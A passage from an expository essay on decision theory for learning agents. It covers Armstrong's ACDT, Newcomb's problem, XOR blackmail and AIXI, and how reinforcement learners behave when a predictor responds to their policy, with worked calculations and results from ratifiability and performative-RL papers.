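Armstrong doesn't specify how the agent should score the graphs. The calculation here is our own and uses ordinary Bayesian updating. Suppose the agent considers two graphs. In one, nothing connects the word and the forecast, so they match half the time. In the other, an arrow runs from word to forecast, and they match 99% of the time. Each loss multiplies the odds in favour of the arrow by 0.99/0.5, so after n losses

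odds on the arrow = initial odds × 1.98ⁿ

If P is the probability of the arrow, another round is worth

(1 − P) × 1 + P × (−0.96) = 1 − 1.96P

The agent leaves when this falls below 0, which happens once P is above about 51%.

| Initial probability of the arrow | Losses before leaving | Probability of the arrow by then |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 4 | 63% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 11 | 65% |
| 1 in a million | 21 | 63% |
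| 0 | Never leaves | 0 |

An agent that thinks the arrow is a thousand times less likely needs only about ten more losses, because each loss almost doubles the odds of the arrow. Scepticism also makes an agent less likely to leave an opponent who guesses at random. An agent that waits for 11 losses will leave such an opponent only once in 2,048 games. Armstrong calls ACDT "somewhat slow and clunky" at learning, and suggests speeding it up by choosing priors that reflect what would convince us that an accurate predictor exists.

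But an initial probability of zero stays zero however many times it is multiplied by 1.98. A CDT player is in this position if its designer, or its philosophy, has fixed the graph in advance. Judging whole plans instead of single words doesn't help such a player. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) proves that the two methods are equivalent for a causal agent, because intervening on its future acts gives it no extra evidence. If the player treats every later word as an intervention too, it values playing until the first win at 2, however often it has lost.

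A player that relies on a fixed graph can also discard the option it needs. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) builds on methods in which a learner uses a causal diagram to discard actions before it starts, while keeping at least one of the best. This saves effort if the diagram is right. But in the exit game, a player that narrowed its options in a similar way, using the graph without an arrow, would discard "leave", because one of the words always looks better.

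### Newcomb's problem

In Newcomb's problem, the agent needs much less confidence in the arrow. If an arrow runs from its choice to a 99% accurate prediction, taking one box is better by $990,000 − $11,000 = $979,000. Without the arrow, taking one box is worse by $1,000. So the agent should take one box if it thinks there is more than a 1 in 980 chance that the arrow exists, even if it is almost certain that the arrow doesn't.

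On the other hand, the evidence is harder to get. A player that says "one" and loses will soon have a reason to try "zero", so its record will cover both words. A causal agent that takes both boxes and finds the opaque one empty has no reason to try anything else. After a hundred empty boxes, it can explain its record just as well by supposing that the opaque box is always empty. Armstrong assumes that the agent has tried both choices a few times, but none of the four steps makes it try both.

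The agent also has to see the results. Armstrong imagines a Newcomb problem in which a predictor that may not exist provides money for a charity that may not exist either. An ACDT agent could only guess whether an arrow belongs in the causal graph, by analogy with problems whose results it had seen.

### Two graphs for one record

The table of losses leaves out the explanation that most causalists would think most likely, which is that the word and the forecast match because the player's disposition causes both. MacDermott and colleagues draw Newcomb's problem in several ways. One graph has an arrow from decision to prediction, which they label non-causal because it only records the association. A graph with only causal arrows has to connect the two differently, for example through a common cause. The two graphs can imply exactly the same frequencies of wins and losses.

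Suppose the agent also considers the common-cause graph. It gives this graph and the arrow a probability of 1 in 1,000 each, and is almost certain that nothing connects word and forecast. A run of losses will eliminate the last hypothesis. Each loss is equally probable under the other two, so they stay equally likely. A causal agent values a round at 1 if there is a common cause and at −0.96 if there is an arrow. The average is 0.02, so the agent keeps playing even after a thousand losses. If it had started with the common cause at 1 in 2,000, half as likely as the arrow, it would have quit after 12 losses.

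Whether the agent ever leaves therefore depends on its initial opinion about these two graphs, which no number of losses can change. In *Causation, decision theory, and Bell's theorem*, Cavalcanti (2009) describes the same difficulty in physics. Quantum mechanics predicts the statistics of certain experiments very well, but several causal accounts of those statistics are possible. Cavalcanti argues that a CDT agent who gives some of these accounts nonzero probability should, in certain situations, bet against quantum mechanics.

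ACDT avoids the stalemate because it first cuts the arrows into the decision in every candidate graph, which rules out a common cause of word and forecast. If the agent finds that the word and the forecast match, it can represent this only by an arrow leading out of the word. The agent learns from its losses how strong the connection is, but Armstrong's design fixes the arrow's direction in advance. One commenter on *CDT going bonkers… forever* said that CDT would work much better with an inaccurate map in which its decision affects the prediction.

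A causalist will object that the player knows, apart from its record, that the forecast came first. Sjölander leaves out the arrow from act to prediction for this reason, calling such an effect logically impossible. Neal likewise stipulates that nothing can change the boxes once the predictor has filled them, but allows people to estimate her accuracy from past episodes. By this reasoning the initial probability of the arrow should be zero, which puts the player in the last row of the table, where it does worse than a player who didn't know the forecast came first.

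Some writers are slower to rule out a causal arrow from the choice to the earlier prediction. Neal mentions Schmidt, who argued in 1998 that a problem with a highly accurate predictor is best seen as involving backward causation, although nothing in his scenario travels back in time in the ordinary sense. McKay wondered in 2004 whether someone facing such a predictor might have reason to think they could influence its past action. She decided that backward causation raised too many new problems, and considered the possibility of cheating instead.

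The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* states the principle that a good decision aims at a good outcome, not at evidence of one. If the arrow in ACDT's causal graph represents only a correlation, an agent that follows ACDT violates this principle and is closer to EDT than the theory's name suggests. I think this is a fair description of ACDT in the exit game, but a weak objection to it, because the agent has stopped losing.

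### Testing the arrow with a coin

The usual way to tell an influence from a common cause is to set the act independently, as in the trial where a coin picks the word in some rounds and play continues after a win. When the coin picks, the word and the forecast would still match 99% of the time if the word influenced the forecast, but only half the time if the two had a common cause.

A player who tosses a coin that the predictor can't foresee will match the prediction half the time, and an ACDT player can wrongly take this as evidence against the arrow. Suppose the agent that gave the arrow 1 chance in 1,000, and was ready to leave after 11 losses, tosses the coin for ten rounds before leaving and wins five of them. Each win divides the odds on the arrow by 50, because the arrow graph allows a mismatch only once in 100 rounds. After the ten rounds, the odds are about 1 in 5.6 million. If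 the agent then chooses its own words again, it will lose 23 more times before it is ready to leave.

The experiment correctly showed what happens when a coin picks the word, but the player then applied that result to rounds in which the player picks the word. *A Guiding Principle for Causal Decision Problems* (2019) studies agents that don't know their causal model but assume that it stays fixed and remains valid under interventions. An arrow from word to forecast doesn't remain valid under interventions, because it describes the player's ordinary choices well but the coin's choices badly.

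The player can fix this by adding a variable that records whether it or the coin picked the word. It can then learn that the match rate is 99% when it chooses and 50% when the coin does, and it will prefer tossing the coin to leaving. If it has no coin for the next round, it will leave. *Decision-Theoretic Foundations for Causal Reasoning* somewhat supports this approach, because it defines cause and effect in terms of decisions and allows causal claims to vary with the decisions available. "My word influences the forecast" could then be true for a player who can only choose the word itself but false for one who can only toss the coin.

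However, the graph with the extra variable isn't the only one that fits the results. A common cause that operates only when the player chooses for itself would produce the same results in both kinds of round. The coin rounds rule out an arrow that always operates, but they don't show whether the player's own choices influence the forecast or merely share a cause with it.

### Blackmail, where the agent must learn that an arrow is absent

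Adding arrows freely is risky, as Armstrong illustrates with the earlier termite letter. The letter comes only if the house is sound and the woman will pay, or if it has termites and she won't. This puzzle is called XOR blackmail, after the logician's "exclusive or". An ACDT agent must consider an arrow from her decision to the letter, which is useful, and one from her decision to the termites, which would lead her to pay.

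Armstrong expects the agent to learn, after enough similar cases, that the second arrow adds no accuracy. Whether it does depends on which cases it counts. Suppose the predictor considers 100 houses, 10 of which have termites:

| | If she always pays | If she always refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Houses with termites | 10 | 10 |
| Letters she receives | 90 | 10 |
| Letters about houses with termites | 0 | 10 |
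| Total paid to the blackmailer | $90,000 | $0 |

An agent that studied only the cases where it received a letter would find that paying always goes with a sound house and refusing always goes with termites. A causal graph with an arrow from its action to the termites would fit those cases perfectly, and the agent would pay. When it includes the cases without a letter, it finds that one house in ten has termites whatever it does, and that its conduct changes how many letters it receives.

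Here selection produces the correlation, with no influence and no common cause. *postCDT* proposes representing this by conditioning a graph on the known values of some variables, such as "the letter arrived". An agent that kept track of this conditioning would not need an arrow from its decision to the termites.

But Armstrong's account has two gaps. One is that the woman makes no decision about the houses that prompt no letter, so an agent that records only its acts has nothing to record for them. It has to record its policy, which is what it would have done if a letter had come. Armstrong suggests the same change so that ACDT can handle counterfactual mugging, a puzzle about a payment that depends on what the agent would have done.

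The other gap is in how the agent reasons after receiving the letter. Once it has learned that its decision influences the letter, it could conclude that if it pays, the house must be sound, since the letter has come. It would then pay even with the correct graph. To refuse, it must hold the probability of termites fixed, because its decision doesn't influence them, while still treating the letter as an effect of that decision. Armstrong says ACDT will refuse, so he presumably has this rule in mind.

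He also considers a more cautious ACDT, which would reverse only the arrows it had cut. It would never consider an arrow to the termites, so it would never pay. He rejects this version because the reversed arrow would have to lead to the agent's decision algorithm, which is a logical object and may not exist physically for the agent to find and put in a graph.

### Learning from other players

Watching others lose could spare the agent most of its own losses. An agent that has seen the predictor beat many people, and thinks there is a 10% chance that its own case is the same, will leave after 4 losses. If it puts that chance above 51%, it will not play at all.

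Armstrong points out that rival theories assume similar agents in similar situations will get similar results, whereas ACDT, like CDT, treats the agent's own decision as a special case. An ACDT agent therefore first has to learn that other agents' results are evidence about its own causal graph. It could do this by comparing its results with theirs in several different games.

An ACDT agent that has learned from the exit game to trust other people's results can also be misled by them. Suppose a lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer. A person has the lesion for life or not at all, so an agent that smoked on some days and tested itself for the lesion every day would find that smoking made no difference to the result. It would have no reason from its own record to add an arrow from smoking to the lesion. But smokers have the lesion more often than non-smokers, so an agent that trusted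 other people's records might add the arrow and give up smoking for no good reason.

### AIXI in a repeated Newcomb problem

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of learning agents, told Armstrong in a comment on ACDT that she had made essentially the same point before. A learning agent has to acquire a model of its environment, whereas philosophers usually assume the agent is given one. Her example was AIXI, an idealised learner that Marcus Hutter devised and that no real computer could run. AIXI considers every computer program that might be turning its actions into observations and rewards, gives more weight to shorter programs, and takes the action with the highest expected reward.

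Kosoy argued that AIXI would learn to take one box if it played Newcomb's problem repeatedly, because its model would predict that taking one box causes the money to appear. She added that one could call AIXI a follower of CDT, but that the "causal" relationships it learns are not the same as physical causation.

AIXI can do this because each program it considers receives the action as an input. As in ACDT, nothing in the model causes the action, so a program can most directly represent a link between AIXI's choices and the contents of the box by making the contents depend on the action. *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox* (2020) notes that this framework lets the environment respond to what AIXI does, but not to its policy or its uncertainty about its next action. The paper proves that choosing optimally can be impossible when rewards may depend on such uncertainty.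 This result doesn't apply to AIXI, but only because its framework excludes these cases.

Others expect AIXI to take both boxes. If it has learned a good deal about how the predictor forecasts by watching her, it might find a program that computes from those observations whether the box is full, without using its next action. It would then regard the contents as settled and take both boxes. But a program that just takes the action as input may be much simpler than one that reproduces the predictor's reasoning. AIXI is again choosing between an arrow from the action to the contents and a common cause of both, and it chooses by program length.

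Length matters less when the shorter program predicts badly. If the program with the link is 100 binary digits longer than one that treats the forecast as a fair coin, it starts with odds of about 1 in 2¹⁰⁰. Each loss in the exit game nearly doubles those odds, so AIXI would leave after 102 losses. If the shorter program instead predicts the forecasts equally well from past observations, the longer one stays less probable.

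*Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) studies a variant called joint AIXI, which explains its own actions with the same kind of rules it uses to explain its observations. Such an agent could represent a common cause of both. Researchers had usually assumed that this design fails, but according to the paper, nobody had analysed it in detail. The paper reports both positive and negative results.

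Another comment on Armstrong's post raised the practical concern that an agent learning such links, if it already knows a lot about ordinary causes, might waste a long time looking for the mechanism by which its choice fills the box. A reply suggested that the agent would eventually understand that the laws of physics predict everything, including the agent itself, and that the predictor is only a special case. Kosoy's later work on infra-Bayesian learning develops her side of this discussion.

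### Two proposals for drawing the graph

If data can't show which graph is right, choosing one requires some other rule. The 2022 workshop paper *Avoiding Calvinist Decision Traps using Structural Causal Models* proposes one. The title presumably alludes to Calvin's doctrine that God has already decided who will be saved, which makes good works a sign of salvation and not a cause. The paper distinguishes temporal CDT, which treats causes as physical processes ordered in time, from structural CDT, which characterizes them by constraints on the sources of variation in a system.

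The paper describes an adversary who can trick a temporal CDT agent into poor choices in a bandit problem, where an agent repeatedly picks among options with unknown payoffs. The exit game has much the same form, with three options. The paper proposes an axiom for deciding which way the arrows in a decision problem point, and stresses that the answer involves the agent's perspective. According to the paper, structural CDT avoids these poor choices and outperforms temporal CDT in a series of standard problems.

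This identifies an ambiguity in CDT. A temporal causalist assigns zero probability to an arrow from the agent's word to the earlier forecast, while a structural causalist may be able to include one. But an agent that accepts an axiom about the direction of arrows assumes it before seeing the data and has not learned it from its losses. The axiom may still be a better principle than ACDT's cut, since the paper argues for it in general terms.

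In a June 2026 paper, Sjölander approaches the problem from outside the agent and asks which decision theory a policymaker should promote, say through education, to make people best off on average. The causal graph can't have an arrow from act to prediction, so it has one from the agent's decision theory to the prediction. For example, a predictor might infer a person's theory from their eye movements or body language.

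For Newcomb's problem the answer is a simple inequality. Let x be the small sum, z the large one, and Δ the amount by which teaching people CDT instead of EDT raises the probability that the predictor expects them to take both boxes. The policymaker should prefer CDT if

Δ < x/z

With the usual payoffs of $1,000 and $1,000,000, EDT is the better theory to teach if the choice of syllabus shifts the predictions by more than 0.1 percentage points.

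Sjölander also introduces "personal decision theory", which tells each agent to maximise its own utility instead of the average for people in its population. He proves that this is the best theory to promote if the agents' models are correct and their theory affects their utility only through their acts. Newcomb's problem can violate the second condition. In the exit game, the first may also fail. An agent with a fully correct personal model would know what each word would earn, and so would know the forecast. It would then say the other word and win, so the predictor could not be accurate.

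Because the paper assumes correct models, it also doesn't explain how an agent could find its graph, and Sjölander leaves repeated decisions to future research. But he describes an intervention that someone could carry out. A school could randomly assign students to a course in CDT or a course in EDT, then have a predictor play the exit game with the graduates. If she matched 99% of their words, those who followed CDT and stayed would lose 96 units each on average, while those who followed EDT and left would lose almost nothing.

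## What do reinforcement learners settle on when the predictor knows their policy?

The simplest reinforcement learner chooses words by their average payoff, and occasionally tries one that doesn't look best. It needs no causal graph. A word that keeps losing gets a low average, so the learner may come to leave the exit game, whatever its designer thinks about causation. Whether it does depends on whether the predictor can foresee the learner's actual move or only how likely the learner is to make it.

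Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, proved the main results about the second kind of predictor. To introduce the problem, they describe a trial in which a driverless car drives carefully on some days and aggressively on others, at random. Other drivers don't know which sort of day it is, so they treat the car the same on both, and the trial will probably favour careful driving. But if thousands of cars then always drive carefully, people notice, cut in front of them and refuse to give way. The trial measured the effect of driving carefully on a given day, not the effect of being known to drive carefully.

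### Rewards that depend on the policy

The usual model in reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process, in which the next state and the reward depend on the current state and the agent's action. In a Newcomblike decision process, both may also depend directly on the agent's policy, the probabilities with which it picks each action. Two agents that take the same action in the same state can therefore get different rewards if one was much more likely to take it. Most of the examples have only one state, so we can write the reward as R(a, π), for an action a and a policy π.

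The learners that Bell and colleagues study keep an action value Q(a), an estimate of what action a pays. In a one-state problem, a learner that takes action a and receives a reward r updates its estimate like this:

new Q(a) = (1 − α) × old Q(a) + α × r

Here α is the learning rate. If it is 1/n on the nth trial of an action, Q(a) is the average reward from that action so far. With several states, the learner also adds an estimate of future reward, and standard methods such as Q-learning and SARSA differ in how they calculate that estimate.

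The learner also needs a rule for turning values into choices. An ε-greedy learner takes the action with the highest value, but with a small probability ε it explores by trying another. A softmax learner picks each action with a probability proportional to exp(Q(a)/β), where β is the temperature. If two actions have values of 10 and 5, it picks the better one 73% of the time at a temperature of 5 and 99.3% of the time at a temperature of 1. Both learners usually explore less over time.

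Neither rule includes a term for the effect of the policy. The learner stores one value estimate for each action, but an action's true value changes whenever the policy does.

### Two predictors in Newcomb's problem

Bell and colleagues put 5 in the transparent box and either 10 or nothing in the opaque one. The predictor reads the learner's policy. If the learner takes one box with probability x, the opaque box is full with probability x, whatever the learner then does. On average, one-boxing pays 10x and two-boxing pays 5 + 10x. The whole policy is worth

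x × 10x + (1 − x) × (5 + 10x) = 5 + 5x

| Chance of one-boxing (x) | One-boxing pays | Two-boxing pays | The policy pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 15 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 14 | 9.5 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

Two-boxing yields 5 more than one-boxing in every row, so a learner whose estimates keep up with its policy shifts towards two-boxing. Each shift moves it down the table and lowers its payoff. It ends up with 5, half of what always one-boxing would yield. The learner doesn't correct this from its record because it compares the actions within each row but never compares rows.

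In most versions of the puzzle, the predictor instead forecasts the action itself, with some accuracy q that the agent cannot change. One-boxing pays 10q and two-boxing pays 5 + 10(1 − q) = 15 − 10q, however often the agent does either. Bell and colleagues point out that this is an ordinary Markov decision process. An ordinary learner solves it, and takes one box if q is above 3/4.

The result of exploring depends on which of the two predictors the learner faces. Suppose a learner that nearly always takes one box explores by taking both. If the predictor bases its prediction on the learner's policy, it has filled the opaque box, so the learner gets 15 and two-boxing looks excellent. If it predicts the action itself, it has left the box empty and the learner gets only 5.

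Meyer, Feldmaier and Shen (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles*, simulated the version with fixed accuracy. They recast Newcomb's problem as an underwater robot's decision about whether to repair an oil leak, with four possible losses from 1,000 to 4,000. Adding 4,000 to each payoff and dividing by 200 gives 10, 0, 15 and 5, the payoffs in the later paper. Each learner made 10,000 decisions, and Meyer and colleagues averaged the results over 50 runs. Their SARSA learner, which explored in one decision out of ten, chose the equivalent of one-boxing when accuracy was high and of two-boxing when it was low. Near the threshold of 0.75, it chose at random. A learner that used plain averages came even closer to the choice with the highest expected utility.

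So there is no single answer to whether reinforcement learners take one box. Bell and colleagues consider their predictor more realistic for AI systems, because a program can act pseudo-randomly while anyone with its source code can work out its probabilities. This seems right unless the predictor also has the seed of the program's random number generator, in which case the learner faces the ordinary problem again.

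### Where a learner can settle

The central result, Theorem 2, is that if a value-based learner settles on a policy, that policy must be ratifiable. Bell and colleagues borrow the word from philosophers. They call a policy "strongly ratifiable" if it takes only actions whose true value is highest when the agent is following that policy.

The theorem has two conditions. The learner must be greedy in the limit, meaning its chance of taking an action whose estimated value isn't the highest shrinks to zero. Its estimates must also become accurate if its policy settles. The standard methods meet the second condition if rewards change continuously with the policy, the learner tries every action infinitely often, and its learning rates shrink at a suitable speed.

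If the policy settles, the rewards settle too, and the estimates approach the true values under that policy. An action that is worse than another must eventually have a lower estimate, and a learner that is greedy in the limit will stop taking it, so only actions that tie for best can remain.

Bell and colleagues prove that a strongly ratifiable policy always exists if rewards and transitions change continuously with the policy (Theorem 3). They first fix the environment as it would be if the agent followed some policy π. The resulting problem is ordinary, so it has at least one optimal policy, and any mixture of its optimal policies is also optimal. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem then guarantees that some policy is optimal for the environment it produces, which makes it strongly ratifiable. The researchers think continuity is realistic because a predictor that can't read exact probabilities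 off the source code can still estimate them by running the program many times.

A ratifiable policy need not be good, as a few small games show. In Death in Damascus, the man gets 10 if he survives and 0 if he doesn't, and Death picks a city with the same probabilities as the man. In the asymmetric version, he gets 5 if Death finds him in Aleppo. In the Coordination Game, the agent and an opponent who follows the same policy each get 2 if both pick a, 1 if both pick b, and nothing otherwise. In loss-averse rock-paper-scissors, the opponent again follows the agent's policy, and a win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −10. We calculated the values from these payoffs.

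| Game | Strongly ratifiable policies | Their value | Best possible value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Two-box | 5 | 10 |
| Death in Damascus | Mix evenly | 5 | 5 |
| Asymmetric Death in Damascus | Aleppo with probability 2/3 | 6.67 | 6.67 |
| Coordination Game | Always a; always b; a with probability 1/3 | 2; 1; 0.67 | 2 |
| Loss-averse rock-paper-scissors | Mix evenly | −3 | 0 |

The last game is the worst case. Someone who always plays rock always draws, because the opponent always plays rock too. Any mixing produces equal numbers of wins and losses, and each loss is ten times as large as each win. Mixing evenly is the only ratifiable policy, and it is the worst policy in the game because it produces the most losses.

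Theorem 5 covers learners that stop exploring. It requires only that all the actions a settled policy still takes have the same value. Actions the learner has abandoned may be better, since it no longer observes their rewards. Bell and colleagues call such a policy "weakly ratifiable". Every policy that always takes the same action qualifies, including one-boxing. For example, a learner might two-box at first and get 5, then switch to one-boxing, get 10, and never experiment again. Because it never updates its outdated estimate of 5 for two-boxing, it keeps one-boxing and getting 10.

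Ending exploration doesn't make every good policy reachable. Bell and colleagues give an example with two actions, where y is the probability of the first. The second action's reward is −100(y − 1/2)², and the first action's reward is always 1 higher. The best policy takes the first action with probability 101/200, because beyond that point the growing penalty outweighs the gain from taking the first action more often. But this policy mixes two actions of unequal value, so it isn't even weakly ratifiable. A learner that compares the two actions' values will take the first more and more often.

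### Learners that never settle

An ε-greedy learner that keeps exploring can't settle on any policy in Death in Damascus. The only ratifiable policy is to choose each city with equal probability, but an ε-greedy learner always favours one. Death is usually in the favoured city, so the other city looks better whenever the learner tries it.

A softmax learner can mix evenly, but at a high temperature it does so whether or not it has learned anything. Bell and colleagues therefore tested whether it learns the right mixture in the asymmetric version. If the man goes to Aleppo with probability y, his expected payoff is 10 − 5y in Aleppo and 10y in Damascus. These are equal at y = 2/3.

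They set the temperature at step n to n^−c, so a larger c means faster cooling, and counted a run as successful if the value of Aleppo was at least 5.5 after 5,000 steps. A learner stuck in Aleppo would get only 5. They ran 20,000 simulations for each value of c that was a multiple of 0.025, and 510,000 for each multiple of 0.005 between 0.5 and 0.55, where the success rate had an odd kink. The learner reliably found the right mixture if it cooled slowly enough. Faster cooling probably fails because the learner commits while its estimates are still poor.

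Slow cooling doesn't always help. Bell and colleagues constructed a game, the "Repellor Problem", to prove this. It has three actions in a circle. The expected reward of each action is the probability of the next action in the circle, plus a bonus that depends on the action's own probability:

4 × 13³ × π(a) × (π(a₁) − 1/4) × (π(a₂) − 1/4) × (π(a₃) − 1/4)

The bonus applies only if all three probabilities are at least 1/4. The only strongly ratifiable policy is to take each action a third of the time. But if the learner drifts to 36%, 32% and 32%, the actions are worth about 2.03, 1.84 and 1.88, so it favours the first even more. Once a probability falls below 1/4, the best action is the one just before the current favourite in the circle, so the learner's favourite keeps moving round the circle.

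A softmax learner in this game almost surely never settles on a policy if it explores forever, uses the same learning rate for all actions, and lowers its temperature towards zero (Theorem 6). Theorem 2 rules out settling on any policy except the even mix. The learner could settle on the even mix only if the differences between its estimates shrank to zero. But near the even mix, each update increases these differences on average, and random variation in the rewards keeps them from staying at exactly zero.

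The Repellor Problem is artificial, but Bell and colleagues suspect that something as simple as loss-averse rock-paper-scissors has the same effect. They could not prove it, but they show five runs of a softmax learner whose temperature falls as 1/log t and five of an ε-greedy learner that explores in 1% of rounds. The ε-greedy learners keep switching from one preferred move to another, and they stay with each one longer than the last, presumably because a longer history takes longer to outweigh. Ten runs are weak evidence about what happens in the limit. In any case, a learner that plays one move for long stretches mostly draws, so it does better than it would by settling on the ratifiable policy and losing 3 per round.

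Game theorists had already seen similar behaviour in "fictitious play", where each player repeatedly responds to how often the other has chosen each move in the past. Bell and colleagues note that fictitious play can settle only on a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player gains by changing strategy alone, and that it may never settle, as Lloyd Shapley showed in 1964. Their setting is more general in one respect, because the environment may respond to a policy in any way, whereas a player in game theory picks a best response. For example, human drivers who bully a careful self-driving car may not be maximising anything.

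### How often a restless learner takes each action

Even if the policy never settles, the share of rounds in which the learner takes each action may still settle. Theorems 7 to 9 limit what these shares can be in one-state problems, for learners whose exploration fades to zero. An action's "habitual" value is its value when the learner always takes it. In Newcomb's problem, the habitual value is 10 for one-boxing and 5 for two-boxing.

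According to Theorem 7, all actions that keep a lasting share of the rounds must have the same habitual value. The learner explores less and less, so nearly every time it takes one of these actions, the action is its current favourite and the predictor expects it. The learner's estimate of the action's value therefore approaches the habitual value. If two of these actions had different habitual values, the one with the lower value would eventually lose its lasting share of the rounds.

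By Theorem 8, if several actions each keep a lasting share of the learner's choices, none of them can be strictly better than all the alternatives while it is the habit. If one were, then each time it became the favourite, it would have some fixed chance of remaining the favourite forever. Eventually it would, and the other actions would lose their share.

Theorem 9 concerns an action whose share falls to zero even though the learner keeps trying it. Some of the trials must have gone badly enough to keep the learner's estimate of the action low. Either the action looks no better than the regular ones when tried during at least one of the regular habits, or it does worse than them when it becomes a habit itself. The theorem assumes that the learner spreads its experiments reasonably over time rather than saving them for unusual moments.

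Under the second possibility, by our own calculation, a learner in Newcomb's problem can take one box nearly all the time even though it can never settle on doing so. Consider an ε-greedy learner that uses plain averages, has mostly taken one box so far, and explores in 1% of rounds. When it tries both boxes, it gets about 15. This lifts its average for two-boxing above the 10 it gets from one box, so two-boxing becomes the favourite. The predictor now expects two-boxing, so the next try yields only 5 and pulls the average down again. Each exploratory round that yields 15 is followed by about one round that yields 5, so two-boxing is the favourite in only about 1% of rounds.

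A learner that began by two-boxing would keep doing so, because it would get nothing whenever it tried one-boxing. So "reinforcement learners two-box" is accurate if it means that two-boxing is the only policy a persistently exploring learner can settle on, but it doesn't describe how every such learner spends its time.

### The exit game, offered afresh each time

Bell and colleagues don't discuss the exit game, so the calculations here are also our own. Suppose a new game starts after every move, including "leave", and the learner treats each round separately. The learner can then try all three options as often as it likes.

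If the predictor forecasts the move itself with 99% accuracy, including exploratory moves, the average payoff is −0.96 for each word and 0 for leaving. These payoffs don't depend on the policy, so an ordinary learner settles on leaving, perhaps after losing only once with each word. While it still explores in one round out of ten, it loses about 0.1 per round on average, and this loss disappears as exploration fades.

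Now suppose that the predictor only samples from the policy. It draws a word with the probabilities the learner would use, given that the learner says a word at all. If x is the probability of "one" in that case, the values are:

"one": 3(1 − x) − x = 3 − 4x

"zero": 3x − (1 − x) = 4x − 1

They add up to 2, as they did for the CDT player, so leaving is never strongly ratifiable, and the only ratifiable policy is to stay and say each word half the time. Unlike the CDT player, this learner wins half its rounds, because the predictor can't foresee its random choices. The even mix is also the best policy available. A softmax learner whose temperature falls slowly will probably find it, since the two words balance each other much as the two cities do in Death in Damascus.

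A mostly greedy learner behaves differently. The table shows the value of each move to a learner that explores in one round out of ten by choosing between the other two options with equal probability.

| Learner's usual move | Value of "one" | Value of "zero" | Value of leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| "one" | −0.79 | 2.79 | 0 |
| "zero" | 2.79 | −0.79 | 0 |
| "leave" | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose the learner starts with "one". It mostly loses, and the average for "one" falls. When it tries "zero", it usually wins, so the learner comes to prefer "zero", which then starts to lose too. Eventually both averages drop below 0 and the learner leaves.

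When the learner's habit is to leave, it says a word only as an experiment and is equally likely to say "zero" or "one", so the predictor can do no better than guess. These experiments earn the learner 1 on average and slowly raise its average payoff for each word. As soon as one of these averages passes 0, the learner goes back to saying that word, the predictor expects it, and the learner loses until the average is negative again.

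In the long run, both averages stay close to 0. The learner's usual move is to leave in about 85% of rounds, or 99% if it explores in only 1% of rounds. It loses whatever it wins while exploring when it returns to the game, so it earns nothing on average, while the even mix would earn 1 per round.

As exploration fades to zero, the theorems also imply that the learner must leave almost every time if the shares of its choices settle. Always saying the same word pays −1 and always leaving pays 0, so by Theorem 7 the learner can't keep a lasting share for both a word and leaving. By Theorem 9, it can't keep lasting shares only for words if it continues to try leaving, which always pays more than −1.

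This learner loses a few times, stops playing, and occasionally tries again. Anyone who mixes evenly can beat this predictor half the time, and the learner stays out only because it predictably repeats choices that succeed. To an observer, however, it would look as if the learner had discovered that the predictor was too good for it.

### Later work under another name

Researchers with more practical aims have since studied much the same problem under the name "performative reinforcement learning". *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2022) considers systems such as recommenders, which change how their users behave. It calls a policy "performatively stable" if it is optimal in the environment it produces, and "performatively optimal" if no other policy would earn more once the environment had responded to that other policy.

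A performatively stable policy is the same thing as a strongly ratifiable policy. Mandal and colleagues mention Bell and colleagues as a possible predecessor, but say that the latter's setting "doesn't lead to a notion of equilibrium" because the environment responds at random. This conclusion seems hasty, since the policy still determines the expected rewards, and both papers use Kakutani's theorem to show that a suitable fixed point exists.

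Mandal and colleagues also give a simple example of the gap between the two kinds of policy. One action has a reward of 1/2 − eθ and the other 1/2 + eθ, where θ is the probability of taking the first action and e is a small positive number. At any given θ, the second action's reward is at least as high, so the stable policy always takes it and gets 1/2. Taking the first action a quarter of the time would give an average reward of 1/2 + e/8, because this raises the second action's reward.

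Mandal and colleagues use repeated retraining. They deploy a policy, let the environment respond, compute the best policy for the new environment, and deploy that. In Death in Damascus, this would alternate between the cities forever. They add a penalty for concentrating on a few actions, and prove that retraining reaches a stable solution of the penalised problem if the penalty is strong enough relative to how sensitive the environment is to the policy.

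We can see how this works by applying their penalty to the two cities. If y is the current chance of going to Aleppo and λ is the strength of the penalty, retraining gives

next y − 1/2 = −(10/λ) × (y − 1/2)

With λ = 20, a man who starts by always going to Aleppo moves to a 25% chance of going there, then 62.5%, then about 44%, and approaches an even mix. With λ below 10, he swings further each time until he again alternates between always going to Aleppo and never going there. But a learner can't learn from the penalty that being predicted to take one box is valuable. In Newcomb's problem with λ = 20, retraining stops at a 37.5% chance of one-boxing, and only because the penalty discourages the learner from always doing the same thing.

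*Performative Reinforcement Learning with Linear Markov Decision Process* (2024) extends the convergence result to problems with too many states to list. It also bounds the distance between the stable policy and the optimal one, and this bound is most useful when the environment responds weakly.

Bell and colleagues left open what happens to policy-gradient methods, which adjust the probabilities of actions directly. Newcomb's problem shows what such a method would need to notice. The policy's value, 5 + 5x, rises by 5 for each unit of x. We can split this slope in two:

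5 = (10x − (5 + 10x)) + 10 = −5 + 10

The −5 is what the learner loses by taking one box more often while the chance of a full box stays the same. The +10 comes from the box being full more often. An ordinary policy-gradient method assumes that the environment is fixed, so it follows the −5 and moves towards two-boxing, as a value-based learner does. This agrees with *Independent Learning in Performative Markov Potential Games* (Sahitaj, Sasnauskas and colleagues, 2025), which proves that in a certain class of games, several policy-gradient learners acting independently reach an approximately stable equilibrium, with an extra error from the environment's response.

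Basu, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Policy Gradient*, add the missing part of the gradient as two terms, one for how rewards respond to the policy and one for how transitions do. In their experiments, the method earned clearly more reward than two methods designed to reach stability. However, the guarantee they proved for one class of problems is fairly loose, because it allows a shortfall of about 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. If each reward lies between −1 and 1, that is half the range of possible discounted totals.

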